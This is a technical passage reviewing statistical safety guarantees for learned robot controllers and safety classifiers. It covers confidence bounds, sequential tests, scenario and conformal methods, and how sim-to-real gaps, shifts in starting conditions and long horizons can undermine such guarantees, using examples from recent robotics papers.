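Recent work still relies on many simulations, but it does not always label complete runs. *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (Malik, Tariq and Akhtar, 2026) studies controllers that steer a vehicle onto a path and keep it there. These hand-designed formulas break down in certain states, such as when a wheeled robot's speed or a drone's thrust reaches zero. The goal is to find the starting conditions from which the vehicle reaches the path without entering such a state or breaking other limits.

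Malik and colleagues train a network to give each starting state a number that reflects how close its trajectory will come to a forbidden state. They don't need to simulate the whole trajectory, because the number must equal either the worst value reached during a short first stretch or the network's number for the state where that stretch ends, whichever is larger. They simulate one short stretch from each of up to 600,000 states, store the results, and train the network until its numbers satisfy this rule.

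They then choose a limit and accept every start whose number is below it. The limit is the lowest number found at any counterexample, which is a state from which the number fails to fall over a further short run or the vehicle breaks a constraint. A single counterexample can therefore shrink the whole accepted region. Finally, they test a million random states and lower the limit again if they find more counterexamples.

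The accepted regions contained almost no unsafe starts, but some covered little of the true region. For a wheeled robot with four state variables, they covered on average 72.0% of the true region when the path was a circle and 83.4% when it was a wave. For a drone moving in a vertical plane, with six state variables, coverage fell to 19.1%. For each of these three cases, Malik and colleagues then simulated a million new starts and found only one unsafe start inside the accepted regions, even after pooling the regions from four training runs.

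These results look much worse than the 99.92% for a helicopter with 29 variables, but most of the gap may come from the stricter demand. The helicopter classifier's false-safe rate of 0.04% would mean about 400 errors in a million test states. Malik and colleagues exclude every start whose number is at or above that of the worst counterexample, including many safe ones. They also ran two earlier neural-network methods through the same tests, and neither covered more than 11.3% of the true region on average in any of the three cases.

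One can also search for a reliable region among controllers instead of starting states. *Policy-Conditioned Koopman Representations for Parameterized Closed-Loop Systems* (Krishnan and Deka, 2026) varies four to six gains in a feedback formula. A single learned model predicts how the closed loop will move for any choice of gains, and the team needs to know for which gains they can trust it. They tested six systems with two to six state variables. Two of these systems run in the physics engine MuJoCo.

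Their procedure tests and shrinks a region in turn:

1. Draw random gains and simulate the true closed loop from a fixed set of starts.
2. Keep the gains for which the model's worst error over 12 time steps is at most 15% and the system stays within its operating limits.
3. Draw the smallest convex shape around the gains that passed, sample new gains inside it, and repeat until the shape settles.
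4. Retrain the model on gains from this region and test 1,500 fresh ones. If fewer than 95% pass, shrink the region and test again.

The last step took at most 14 rounds on any system. This meant testing up to about 21,000 choices of gains, each simulated from every starting state in the fixed set. For a two-link robot arm, the procedure did not converge with an error limit of 15%, so the team raised the limit to 20%.

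Up to one in twenty of the sampled gains in what Krishnan and Deka call a verified region may fail the test, a far looser standard than one error in a million. Because the region is convex, it has no holes, so a pocket of bad gains in the middle stays inside however often the outer edge shrinks. The label describes how accurate the predictions are over 12 steps, which is 0.6 seconds for most of the systems. Krishnan and Deka point out that a controller inside the region need not stabilise the plant.

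## What statistical guarantee can a safety classifier carry?

A guarantee has to cover starts that nobody has simulated, so for a classifier it takes the form of a probability. Let D be a distribution over initial conditions, such as the one that gives every point in the braking car's rectangle the same chance. Call a start accepted if the classifier labels it safe. The quantity to bound is

p = P(x is unsafe, given that the classifier accepts x), where x comes from D.

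A typical guarantee is "with 95% confidence, p is at most 0.3%", where p is the probability that the next start the classifier accepts is unsafe. The 95% refers to the test that produced the bound. If many engineers each ran such a test on fresh samples, at most one in twenty would get a bound below the true p.

This is much weaker than "every accepted start is safe". The accepted region can contain many unsafe starts if D rarely produces them. The car is deterministic, so each start either always ends in a crash or never does. A classifier with its boundary at d = v²/11 has a p of 3.75%. One of the starts it wrongly accepts is 85 metres from the obstacle at 30 m/s. The car needs 90 metres to stop, so an operator who always begins there crashes every time. The bound applies only when the starts in actual use are drawn from D.

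### A clean test

To test the accepted starts, an engineer draws starts from D, discards those that the classifier rejects, and simulates the rest. Discarding costs nothing because it needs no simulation. If the true failure probability is p, then n independent runs all end safely with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

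The 3 is approximately the natural logarithm of 20. With 95% confidence, a thousand runs without a failure bound the failure probability at 3/1000, or 0.3%. The table shows how many failure-free runs an engineer needs.

| Failure probability to rule out | Clean runs at 95% confidence | Clean runs at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| one in a million | 3.0 million | 6.9 million |
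| one in a billion | 3.0 billion | 6.9 billion |

Raising the confidence takes few extra runs, because the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of one over the permitted error. Showing that failures are rare takes many runs. The formula doesn't contain the number of state variables or the size of the network, so a thousand clean runs of a humanoid support the same bound as a thousand clean runs of the car. Proofs, however, get harder as the number of state variables or the size of the network grows.

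Civil aviation requires a much lower failure probability than a thousand runs can demonstrate. Under EASA's guidance on system safety for large aeroplanes, AMC 25.1309, a catastrophic failure condition must have an average probability of the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. If each run simulates one hour, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 340,000 years of simulated flight without a failure. A thousand processors, each simulating flight a thousand times faster than real time, could finish in about four months. But the simulator would have to be accurate enough that its errors almost never hide a failure, and failure-free runs are not evidence of that accuracy.

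### When some runs fail

The Clopper–Pearson interval extends the same reasoning to k failures in n runs. Its upper end is the failure probability at which k or fewer failures would have only a 2.5% chance. Its lower end is the one at which k or more failures would have only a 2.5% chance. In symbols, the two ends solve

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n,i) pᵢₙ(upper) = 0.025 and Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n,i) pᵢₙ(lower) = 0.025,

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n, and pᵢₙ(p) is shorthand for pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ.

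Three failures in 1,000 runs give an observed failure rate of 0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06% to 0.87%. Only the upper end matters for safety, so an engineer can use a one-sided 95% bound instead, which is 0.77%. For zero, one, two and three failures in n runs, the one-sided bounds are roughly 3.0/n, 4.7/n, 6.3/n and 7.8/n. Ruling out a failure probability of 0.1% therefore takes about 4,700 runs if the test plan allows one failure, compared with 3,000 if it allows none.

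The engineer has to choose the test plan before seeing the results. Suppose the true failure probability is 1%, and an engineer tests in batches of 299 runs until one batch has no failures. A single batch has a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of ten batches passes is 40%. The chance of a pass grows in the same way if the engineer refits the classifier after each failed batch and the new versions are no better.

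One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the attempts, giving half of the 5% to the first attempt, a quarter to the second, and so on. The tenth attempt then needs 988 clean runs instead of 299, which is often feasible.

A sequential test lets the engineer look at the results after every run. Abraham Wald developed the standard version in the 1940s. The engineer picks an unacceptable failure rate, say 1%, and an acceptable one, say 0.1%, and keeps a ratio L that starts at 1. Each safe run multiplies L by 0.99/0.999, and each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.001, which is 10. The classifier passes if L falls to 1/100 and fails if L rises to 100. If its true failure rate is 1% or more, its chance of passing is at most 1%, however long testing continues. Passing takes 509 runs if there are no failures, and each failure adds about 254. A fixed test at the same confidence takes 459 runs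 but allows no failures.

### Retesting inside a training loop

*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) builds repeated tests into the search for a policy. The program finds a policy that works on a set of stored scenarios, then tests it on random new ones. If the policy fails, the program adds the failing scenarios to the set and searches again. Testing ends when the results support a failure probability of at most 1% with 99% confidence. The method uses no classifier, which amounts to accepting every start that D produces.

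A policy passes only if it completes well over 1,000 random scenarios in a row without a failure. A policy with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000 scenarios without a failure, so even 200 attempts, each on fresh scenarios, would keep the total risk of a wrong pass below 1%.

Curcio and colleagues' theorem allows a simulated humanoid to fall in one scenario out of a hundred, and it covers only scenarios from the simulator's default distribution. It doesn't support their claim that their policy guarantees the humanoid "never falls regardless of its initial state".

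They also ran the safety part of the test on 25 published policies for four simulated robots, and only six passed. However, a test that permits no failures also rejects good policies. A policy with a 0.1% failure rate has a 63% chance of failing at least once in the test's 1,000 runs, so some of the other 19 may have failure rates well under 1%.

### An ellipsoid and a support vector machine

Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, derived a numerical guarantee for a learned safe set. Their networks imitate model predictive control, which chooses each action by solving an optimisation problem over the next few steps. For one system, storing all the solutions in advance took 692 kB. A network with six layers of six units took 1.9 kB and needed only 1.5% more time on average to bring the system to rest. The network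 learned from examples instead of by trial and error, but like a reinforcement-learning policy, it has no built-in proof of safety. The original controller is proven to respect its limits, but that proof doesn't cover the network because the network only approximates the controller.

The two test systems were a pair of masses connected by springs and a pendulum on a cart, each with four state variables. Following Quindlen's thesis, a start counts as safe if the state and the control force stay within their limits throughout the run. The team simulated three sets of starts, separate from the data that trained the networks:

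- 20,000 to fit the safe sets;
- 10,000 to compare each network with the exact controller from the same starts;
- 40,000 to validate the result.

They fitted two kinds of safe set. The first is an ellipsoid, the set of starts x with xᵀEx ≤ 1, where E is a symmetric matrix. The program minimizes the sum of E's diagonal entries, which makes the ellipsoid large, while keeping every failing start in the fitting data outside it. The second is a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel. In the table below, coverage is the share of the exact controller's safe starts that lie in the set, and the values in the last column hold with more than 99.9% confidence.

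| System | Safe set | Coverage | Unsafe share of accepted validation starts | Guaranteed probability of a safe run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two masses | ellipsoid | 70.5% | 0 | 98.5% |
| Two masses | support vector machine | 98.3% | 1.6% | 96.9% |
| Pendulum | ellipsoid | 53.3% | 0 | 97.0% |
| Pendulum | support vector machine | 83.1% | 1.8% | 95.1% |

For the two masses, the support vector machine's set is too large. It covers 98.3% of the exact controller's safe starts, but the network had only 97.7% as many safe starts, so the set must include some that the exact controller can handle and the network can't.

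The guarantees in the last column come from Hoeffding's inequality. If r is the true probability of a safe run and r̂ is the share of safe runs among n accepted validation starts, then

P(|r̂ − r| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²).

Karg and Lucia choose t so that the right-hand side is below 0.1%, then subtract t from r̂. For the two masses, t is 1.5 percentage points, which requires about 17,000 accepted starts. With 17,000 clean runs, the formula for a clean test gives a failure probability of at most 0.04% at the same confidence, so the ellipsoid's guarantee could have been 99.96% instead of 98.5%. For the pendulum, the same calculation gives about 99.8% instead of 97%.

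Hoeffding's inequality is loose here because it allows for as much random variation as a coin toss produces, while a rate near zero varies much less. Its margin shrinks with the square root of n, so ruling out a failure probability of one in a million at 95% confidence would take about 1.8 trillion clean runs, compared with three million by the exact formula.

### Why the data must be separate

The expression (1 − p)ⁿ is correct only if p was fixed before the engineer drew the test starts. The fitting data don't meet this condition, because the ellipsoid was fitted to exclude every failing start in them. Its false-safe error on those 20,000 starts is therefore zero, however high it is elsewhere. In the extreme case, a classifier that rejected only the failing starts in its fitting data would make no false-safe errors on that data but would accept practically every new unsafe start.

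Testing a policy from the same starting states used in training can make it look safer than it is, because most of its training took place near those states. Validation data also no longer provide an independent test once somebody uses them to adjust the classifier's threshold.

The test runs must also be independent. Successive states on one trajectory share its outcome, so 100 states from each of ten runs count as ten tests, not a thousand. Samari, Abate and colleagues note in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) that collecting one independent trajectory per sample is slow, costly and disruptive on real equipment, so such methods are mainly suited to simulators.

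### Proving each test case

A controller that steers by camera may see many different images from the same position, depending on the light and the surroundings, and a single simulated run tests only one sequence of them. In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) sample starting points and test each one by trying to prove safety for all the images the controller might see.

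They first train a generator, a network that turns a vehicle's position and ten extra numbers into an image. The extra numbers stand for everything else that affects the picture. For each of 2,000 independent starts, a verification program then tries to prove that the vehicle stays in its lane for K steps, whatever values the ten numbers take. If the proof succeeds for V of N starts, then with confidence 1 − δ,

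P(safe for K steps) ≥ V/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)).

This bound again uses Hoeffding's inequality. With 2,000 starts and 95% confidence, the square-root term is 3.0 percentage points, so the guarantee can't exceed 97% even if every proof succeeds. The formula for a clean test would give 99.85%. V/N is a cautious estimate because a failed proof doesn't show that a start is unsafe.

The team trained controllers with this check in mind for a taxiing aircraft in a flight simulator, a car in a driving simulator and a physical car at one-tenth scale. In all three settings, the guaranteed probability was well above that of three earlier methods. The guarantee depends on the assumption that the generator can produce a nearly identical version of every image the camera could record, which the team cannot check for every possible scene. The images are greyscale and only 8 by 16 pixels, and the team adapted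 the generator to the physical car with 400 hand-labelled photographs.

### Scenario bounds

The scenario approach can fit a region and bound its error with the same runs. It requires a region with a fixed number m of adjustable parameters, and a fitting problem that is convex, which means roughly that any local optimum is also the best solution overall. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw N starts independently from D and simulate each one.
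2. Turn each run into a constraint on the region. For an ellipsoid, a failing start must lie outside, and a safe start adds no constraint.
3. Find the best region that meets all the constraints.
4. Find the smallest ε for which Σᵢ₌₀ᵐ⁻¹ C(N,i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β.

With confidence 1 − β, a new start from D then violates its constraint with probability at most ε. The bound holds because at most m of the runs determine the solution. Deleting any of the others would leave the region unchanged, so they act much like independent tests.

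With one parameter, the sum reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ, the formula for a clean test. For the braking car at a fixed 20 m/s, the region could be all distances beyond b, the longest distance from which a sampled run crashed. After 1,000 runs, we can be 95% confident that the probability of a new start lying beyond b and still crashing is at most 0.3%. This bound doesn't require a separate test.

The ellipsoids of Karg and Lucia also fit this scheme. A symmetric matrix for four state variables has ten free entries, so m is 10. If the 20,000 fitting starts were independent, ε is about 0.11% at 99.9% confidence. This is a share of all starts, including rejected ones, so if the ellipsoid contains half of all starts, at most 0.23% of the accepted ones are unsafe. The fitting runs alone would then have supported a stronger guarantee than the published one. The formula doesn't cover a support vector machine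 with a Gaussian kernel, which has no fixed number of parameters.

Samari and colleagues compare scenario bounds to "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard framework in learning theory. "Probably" refers to the confidence 1 − β, and "approximately" to the permitted violation ε.

A region that meets every constraint can be very small, so a more general version of the theorem lets the engineer discard some of the runs and accept a larger ε. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, apply this version to policies for CartPole, a pole-balancing task, and Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. From 1,000 trajectories, they compute lower and upper bounds on the probability that a policy breaks its safety constraints, with δ, the permitted chance of error, set to 0.001. They also compute a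 strict and a lenient estimate of the safe region, then continue training from starting states that tend to lead into the gap between the two.

For CartPole, the lower and upper bounds on the share of runs that break the constraints were 21% and 48% after the first round of training and 10% and 15% after the second. For Ant, they fell from 11% and 41% to 9% and 18%. Ordinary further training left the upper bounds at 43% for CartPole and 45% for Ant. The new method clearly helps, but a policy that may break its constraints in 15% of runs is still poor, so a high-confidence guarantee can be valid even when the controller is unsafe.

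### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes a finished model and adds a margin for its errors. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction. For a model that predicts a number, it works as follows:

1. Set aside n calibration examples that played no part in training.
2. Compute the model's error on each one.
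3. Sort the errors and take the one with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new input, report the model's prediction plus or minus q.

The true value lies in this interval with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest error. If the new example comes from the same distribution as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds for any model and any shape of distribution.

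An engineer can apply the same idea to a safety classifier by recording its output for n calibration starts that all end in failure and using the highest output as the new limit for acceptance. A further unsafe start exceeds this limit with probability at most 1/(n + 1), or 0.1% for 999 starts. This bounds the share of unsafe starts that the classifier accepts, which is not the same as p. If 30% of all starts are unsafe, as in the car's rectangle, at most 0.03% of all starts are both unsafe and accepted.

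The basic guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. In the example with 99 calibration errors, about 6% of calibration sets would produce intervals that contain the true value less than 85% of the time. Samari and colleagues point to stricter variants that hold for the particular calibration set, with a stated confidence. In the example, using the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th would widen the intervals but give more than 95% confidence that they contain the true value at least 90% of the time.

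### Correcting a learned safe set

In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) use conformal prediction to shrink a safe set until it meets a guarantee. They train a network to estimate how close the system will come to failure over roughly the next second if it is steered as safely as possible. A positive estimate predicts safety, but the network makes errors, so they raise the threshold for calling a start safe from zero to a value δ, chosen so that at most 0.1% of the starts above it are unsafe. This bound is on p itself and holds with confidence 1 − 10⁻¹⁶. By the formula for a clean test, that confidence would take about 37,000 runs, only twelve times as many as 95% confidence.

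The certified set covered 24.6% of the state space for a drone moving vertically. A numerical solution gave 26.2% as the true figure. The certified set covered 93.7% for a quadrotor with 13 state variables, 76.1% for a model race car with seven, and 97.1% for an artificial system with 40.

With the same correction, an earlier training method reached 71.3% for the quadrotor and 38.2% for the artificial system. It reached 0% for the vertical drone and the race car because no limit produced a set that met the requirement. Conformal prediction gives a valid guarantee for any network, but if the network is bad, the set the guarantee covers can be empty.

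### An unknown plant

Ma and colleagues combine conformal prediction with reachability analysis for systems whose equations are unknown. They train a network on data to predict the plant's next state, then run the real closed loop from 1,000 random starts and measure the prediction error at each step. They use conformal prediction to turn these errors into a tube around each predicted trajectory, wide enough to contain the entire true trajectory with 90% probability. Finally, they compute the tubes for 2,000 new starts and count how many avoid the unsafe set.

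The 90% guarantee has to hold for all steps together. The simplest way is to divide the permitted 10% error evenly among the steps, so over 50 steps each may fail with probability 0.2%. That needs at least 499 calibration runs, and 1,000 runs are enough for about 100 steps. The team also tried a newer technique that scores each trajectory by its largest weighted error over all steps. They used 100 of the runs to tune the weights and the other 900 to calibrate. In most tasks the two techniques gave nearly the same result.

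The final guarantee multiplies three factors:

P(safe for K steps) ≥ (V/N − 0.030) × 0.90 × 0.95.

V/N is the share of tubes that avoid the unsafe set, 0.030 is Hoeffding's margin for 2,000 starts, 0.90 is the probability that the tube contains the trajectory, and 0.95 is the confidence. With these values, even a perfect policy can't score above 83%. On CartPole, the policy trained with this method kept a high guarantee for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds. None of the policies from five other methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps.

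Multiplying by 0.90 requires a stronger assumption than conformal prediction justifies. The theorem assumes that the tube is reliable for every individual start, but calibration ensures this only on average, and the unreliable tubes could be concentrated among the starts that passed. Subtracting 0.10 instead avoids the assumption. The two results are close when nearly all tubes are safe. If the first factor is 0.97, multiplying gives 87.3% and subtracting gives 87.0%. If it is 0.50, multiplying gives 45% and subtracting gives 40%.

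The same data also give a much simpler bound. The 1,000 calibration runs are independent runs of the real closed loop, so if all of them stay safe, the failure probability is at most 0.3% with 95% confidence. This bound is far stronger than any the tubes can give, but it applies only to the average over D. The tubes give a separate result for each starting state, and engineers can use them during training to push the policy away from unsafe states.

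## What can a safety classifier miss?

A valid statistical bound on the failure rate of accepted starting states can still mislead an operator whose starting states or plant differ from those in the test.

### Errors at the boundary

Two almost identical starts can lie on opposite sides of the safe set's boundary, so that one ends safely and the other in a crash. Classifiers therefore make most of their errors near the boundary. The car's classifier, with its boundary at d = v²/11, is 97.3% accurate over the whole rectangle but wrong about every start with d between v²/11 and v²/10.

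Only 3.75% of the starts that the classifier accepts are unsafe, but a driver who always picks the highest accepted speed will crash from every distance up to 90 metres. At 50 metres from the obstacle, for example, the highest accepted speed is just under 23.5 m/s, but the car can stop only from speeds below 22.4 m/s, so it hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. A planning program that searches for the fastest permitted start would choose the same unsafe starts.

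A safety margin, such as a boundary at v²/9, solves this problem but rejects some safe starts. An engineer can check whether a margin is wide enough by running extra tests from the edge of the accepted region. With the boundary at v²/11, the first such run crashes, while tests spread evenly over the accepted starts need about 27 runs on average to find a crash.

### Unsafe pockets between the samples

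A trained network can also fail in a small region far from the main boundary, because training does little to constrain its output for states that rarely came up. If the car's policy failed from a region of starting states spanning 1 metre in position and 0.5 m/s in speed, an engineer would need about 18,000 random runs for a 95% chance of sampling it at least once. Even then, one unsafe run may not be enough, because a support vector machine with a low cap on each example's weight may leave that run on the wrong side of the boundary and label the whole region safe.

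A recent result suggests that dense simulation can find nearly all failures when a system has few state variables. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) divided the starting distances and speeds of a simulated emergency-braking car into 10,000 cells. Their program simulated many starts in each cell and found crashes in 3,464 cells. Formal analysis then proved the other 6,536 cells safe, so the simulations had missed no cell containing a crash. But this system has only two state variables, and sampling every cell that densely would be infeasible with twelve.

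Engineers can also look for pockets of unsafe behavior by examining the network itself. Marzari and colleagues compare programs that map the inputs for which a policy picks an unsafe action. On an aircraft collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate one covered about 90% of the unsafe inputs in under a second, with an error of 0.02%. An engineer could run extra simulations from the regions on such a map. The map covers only single decisions, not whole runs.

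### The simulator and the real plant

Suppose the simulated car brakes at 5 m/s² but the real one manages only 4.5. The real car needs v²/9 metres to stop, so the unsafe area grows from 900 to 1,000 of the rectangle's 3,000 units. A classifier that reproduces the simulator perfectly accepts 2,100 units, but the real car collides from 100 of these, or 4.8%. More simulation doesn't help, because a million collision-free simulated runs would support an upper bound on the collision rate of 0.0003%, about 16,000 times lower than the true rate.

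Training can make the mismatch worse. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, notes that a policy can perform very well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's inaccuracies. A walking policy might learn a way of pushing off that works only on the simulated floor. If the same simulator supplies the labels, the classifier will accept starts that depend on this trick.

In *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation*, Bianco, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to fly a 38 cm wide quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, through a swinging opening of 25 by 80 cm. It succeeded in 99.3% of 1,000 flights in the training simulator, 81% of 100 flights in a more detailed simulator, and 8 of 10 real flights. With only ten real flights, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 49% to 94%, but even its upper end is below 99.3%. Most of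 the drop in success appeared in the second simulator, so testing in a simulator not used for training can reveal much of this drop before any real flights.

*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) compared five policies in simulation and on a real low-cost robot arm that moves household objects. Four were learned from demonstrations instead of reinforcement learning, and the fifth was a language model that wrote control code. The simulator ranked all five in the same order as the real arm but overestimated their success rates by 9 to 31 percentage points. That simulator is good enough for choosing between policies, but a safety classifier needs more than a correct ranking because it must predict whether a particular run will succeed.

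The size of the gap between simulation and hardware depends on what the requirement measures. In *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy that rights a fallen quadrotor did about as well on hardware as in simulation, except in how far the quadrotor drifted. The paper attributes this difference mainly to an unreliable motion sensor. A classifier for "ends upright" might therefore work on the real quadrotor even though one for "stays within a metre" would not.

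In *ASTER* (2026), a quadrotor carrying a hanging load reached top speeds within about 6% of the simulated ones. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a 6% error in speed would change the braking car's stopping distance by about 12%, which is more than the difference between v²/11 and v²/10.

Sensors and actuators can cause a gap between simulated and real performance even when the task is identical. Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026), in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, trained an agent to play video games in simulation, then had it watch a real screen through a camera and press keys on an emulated keyboard. Its performance fell by 1,160% of the human level. An agent trained directly on the physical set-up reached about 49% of the human level, so the games were still playable on that set-up.

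Engineers have several ways to reduce the problem, each with its own weakness:

- They can make the uncertain constant an input and accept a start only if it is safe for every plausible value. For the car, allowing braking rates down to 4.5 m/s² moves the boundary to v²/9. This covers only the differences that somebody thought of.
- They can tune the simulator until it reproduces recordings from the real machine. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) reports where this broke down. A policy for the humanoid Digit failed outright at walking backward, so the recordings contained no valid backward walking, and no setting of the simulator reproduced the falls.
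- They can bound the error of a simple model. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, train a network to bound the difference between a mathematical model and a detailed simulator, with a guarantee for the whole state space. The remaining difference between the detailed simulator and the real machine is outside the guarantee.

Real trials are the only direct check, and they are expensive. Ten hardware runs without a failure put an upper bound of 26% on the failure probability, with 95% confidence. SureSim, a method described in *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), tries to learn more from a few real trials by pairing each with a simulated run and combining them with many simulated runs. The simulated runs narrow the confidence interval only if the paired outcomes tend to agree. When the correlation between paired outcomes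 was low, the simulated runs added nothing to the real trials.

### Starts and surroundings that the test left out

Even with a perfect simulator, the failure rate depends on the mix of starts. With the boundary at v²/11, the rate is 3.75% if all starts in the rectangle are equally likely. For the same classifier and car, it rises to 22% on a motorway where every start is between 25 and 30 m/s, because the strip of errors is widest at high speed and the classifier accepts fewer starts there.

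If no accepted start is more than k times as likely in use as it was in the test, the failure rate in use is at most k times the tested rate. For the motorway, k is 14, so the failure rate in use is at most 53%. This limit is reliable, but the actual rate may be much lower. Calculating the limit also requires the engineer to know roughly which starts will occur. If starts occur in use that had no chance of appearing in the test, k is infinite and the rule gives no useful limit.

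The surroundings can change too. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three ways of training a humanoid to walk, including domain randomization, which varies the simulator's physical constants during training. Policies from all three methods walked in a laboratory with uneven and slippery floors, so a test there would not have distinguished them. On rougher ground, every policy trained with domain randomization fell, while every policy trained with the study's own method kept walking.

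Bianco and colleagues measured an even larger drop when they took policies trained on stationary openings and tested them on swinging ones. A policy that received the exact positions of the drone and the opening succeeded in 31.5% of the simulated flights, and one that relied on camera features succeeded in 6.6%. When trained on moving openings, the two kinds of policy had succeeded in 100% and 99.3% of flights, respectively. The opening's range of positions also differed between the two tasks, so its motion may not explain the whole drop.

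Formal certificates have the same weakness, because a barrier certificate covers only the obstacles that existed when the engineer computed it. One new obstacle can invalidate it. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) repair the certificate only in a box around the new obstacle. If adjusting the certificate isn't enough, they also change the policy inside the box, and as a last resort they retrain both there. On four test systems with five new obstacles each, the repair always succeeded and took tens of seconds on average, while retraining from scratch mostly failed. Reward was 16.2% lower on average with the repaired policies.

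A safety classifier allows a similar shortcut if the engineer has stored whole trajectories, not just the labels. If the policy can't sense the new obstacle, the old trajectories are still correct, and a program can relabel the ones that pass through it as unsafe. If the policy reacts to obstacles, the engineer has to re-simulate the trajectories that come near the new obstacle.

### Failures after the horizon

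A controller that rarely fails in short runs can still be likely to fail in a long one. The humanoid policy in *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* fell in about 2% of its 30-second runs. If falls come at a constant rate, 34% of ten-minute runs and 92% of one-hour runs would include a fall. But the rate could drop once the robot settles into a steady gait, or rise as small heading errors add up.

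Simulation time grows in proportion to the horizon, so simulating an hour takes 120 times as long as simulating 30 seconds. Some tasks don't need a longer horizon because they end naturally. The braking car, for example, stays safe once it has stopped. For a task that continues, an engineer can require each run to finish inside a small region around the goal and prove with a Lyapunov function that no trajectory leaves this region. If the region contains no unsafe states, a run that reaches it without a violation stays safe indefinitely. This works for a drone that should hover, but not for a robot that keeps walking, because it never settles at a goal.

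### One start, several outcomes

Wind, sensor noise and wear can make runs from the same start end differently. If the car's braking rate in each run is equally likely to be any value between 4.5 and 5.5 m/s², a car starting from 42 metres at 20 m/s crashes whenever the rate is below 4.76, which happens in 26% of runs. A single simulation would still have a 74% chance of labelling this start safe.

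The real flights of Bianco and colleagues show how hard this is to avoid. In both failed flights, the drone crossed too low and hit the bottom edge of the opening. The opening's swing stayed within the range seen in successful flights, and one of the failed flights also began from a position comparable to those of the successes. A classifier given only the starting position and the opening's motion would have had little basis for predicting these failures.

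If the engineer labels a start safe only when ten runs in a row succeed, the start at 42 metres passes about 5% of the time instead of 74%, but each label takes up to ten simulations. When a disturbance stays constant during a run, measuring it and adding it to the classifier's inputs takes fewer simulations.

The statistical test remains valid if each test run draws a fresh disturbance from the right distribution, because p then averages over disturbances as well as starts. But even a correctly accepted start may now carry some risk, and the engineer has to decide how much is acceptable.

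### More varying quantities

Adding inputs makes the boundary harder to learn, partly because the samples spread out. With 20,000 random starting states, the typical spacing between neighboring samples is less than 1% of each quantity's range when two quantities vary, but more than 40% when twelve do.

The region near the boundary also takes up more of the space as more quantities vary. If the safe set is a box and the classifier makes it 1% too long in every direction, 2% of the accepted starting states are unsafe with two varying quantities, 11% with 12, and 25% with 29.

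Real safe sets can be much easier to learn than this calculation suggests, as the helicopter classifier of Phan and colleagues showed. Whether the helicopter hits the ground may depend mainly on a few combinations of its 29 variables, such as height and rate of descent.

### Controllers that steer by camera

A controller that uses a camera can be affected by anything that changes the picture, such as light and weather. To simulate or verify such a controller, engineers replace the camera with a surrogate, a network that generates an image for a given state. Earlier studies mostly used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. A GAN varies its images using random numbers that have no direct physical meaning, so a proof that covers all values of these numbers doesn't show which lighting or weather conditions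 it covers.

Akinwande and colleagues instead use a stochastic world model, a small network that generates the image from the state and a few extra inputs. The state determines the geometry of the scene, and the extra inputs change its appearance. Each extra input represents a physical quantity and has a fixed range. A proof over all values in these ranges covers a range of conditions that an engineer can name.

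The main test is the emergency-braking car. The car starts at a distance of 0 to 60 metres and a speed of 0 to 30 m/s, and it makes 20 decisions a second for 11.9 seconds. One network uses the image to estimate the distance, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning controls the brakes.

| Surrogate | Verifier | Cells proved safe | Cells with a crash | Undecided | Computing time (GPU-hours) |
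|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN | earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The team had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells. Most of the crashes are unavoidable because the model car can brake at no more than 7.93 m/s². From about 32% of the starting region, it would collide even if it braked fully from the first moment.

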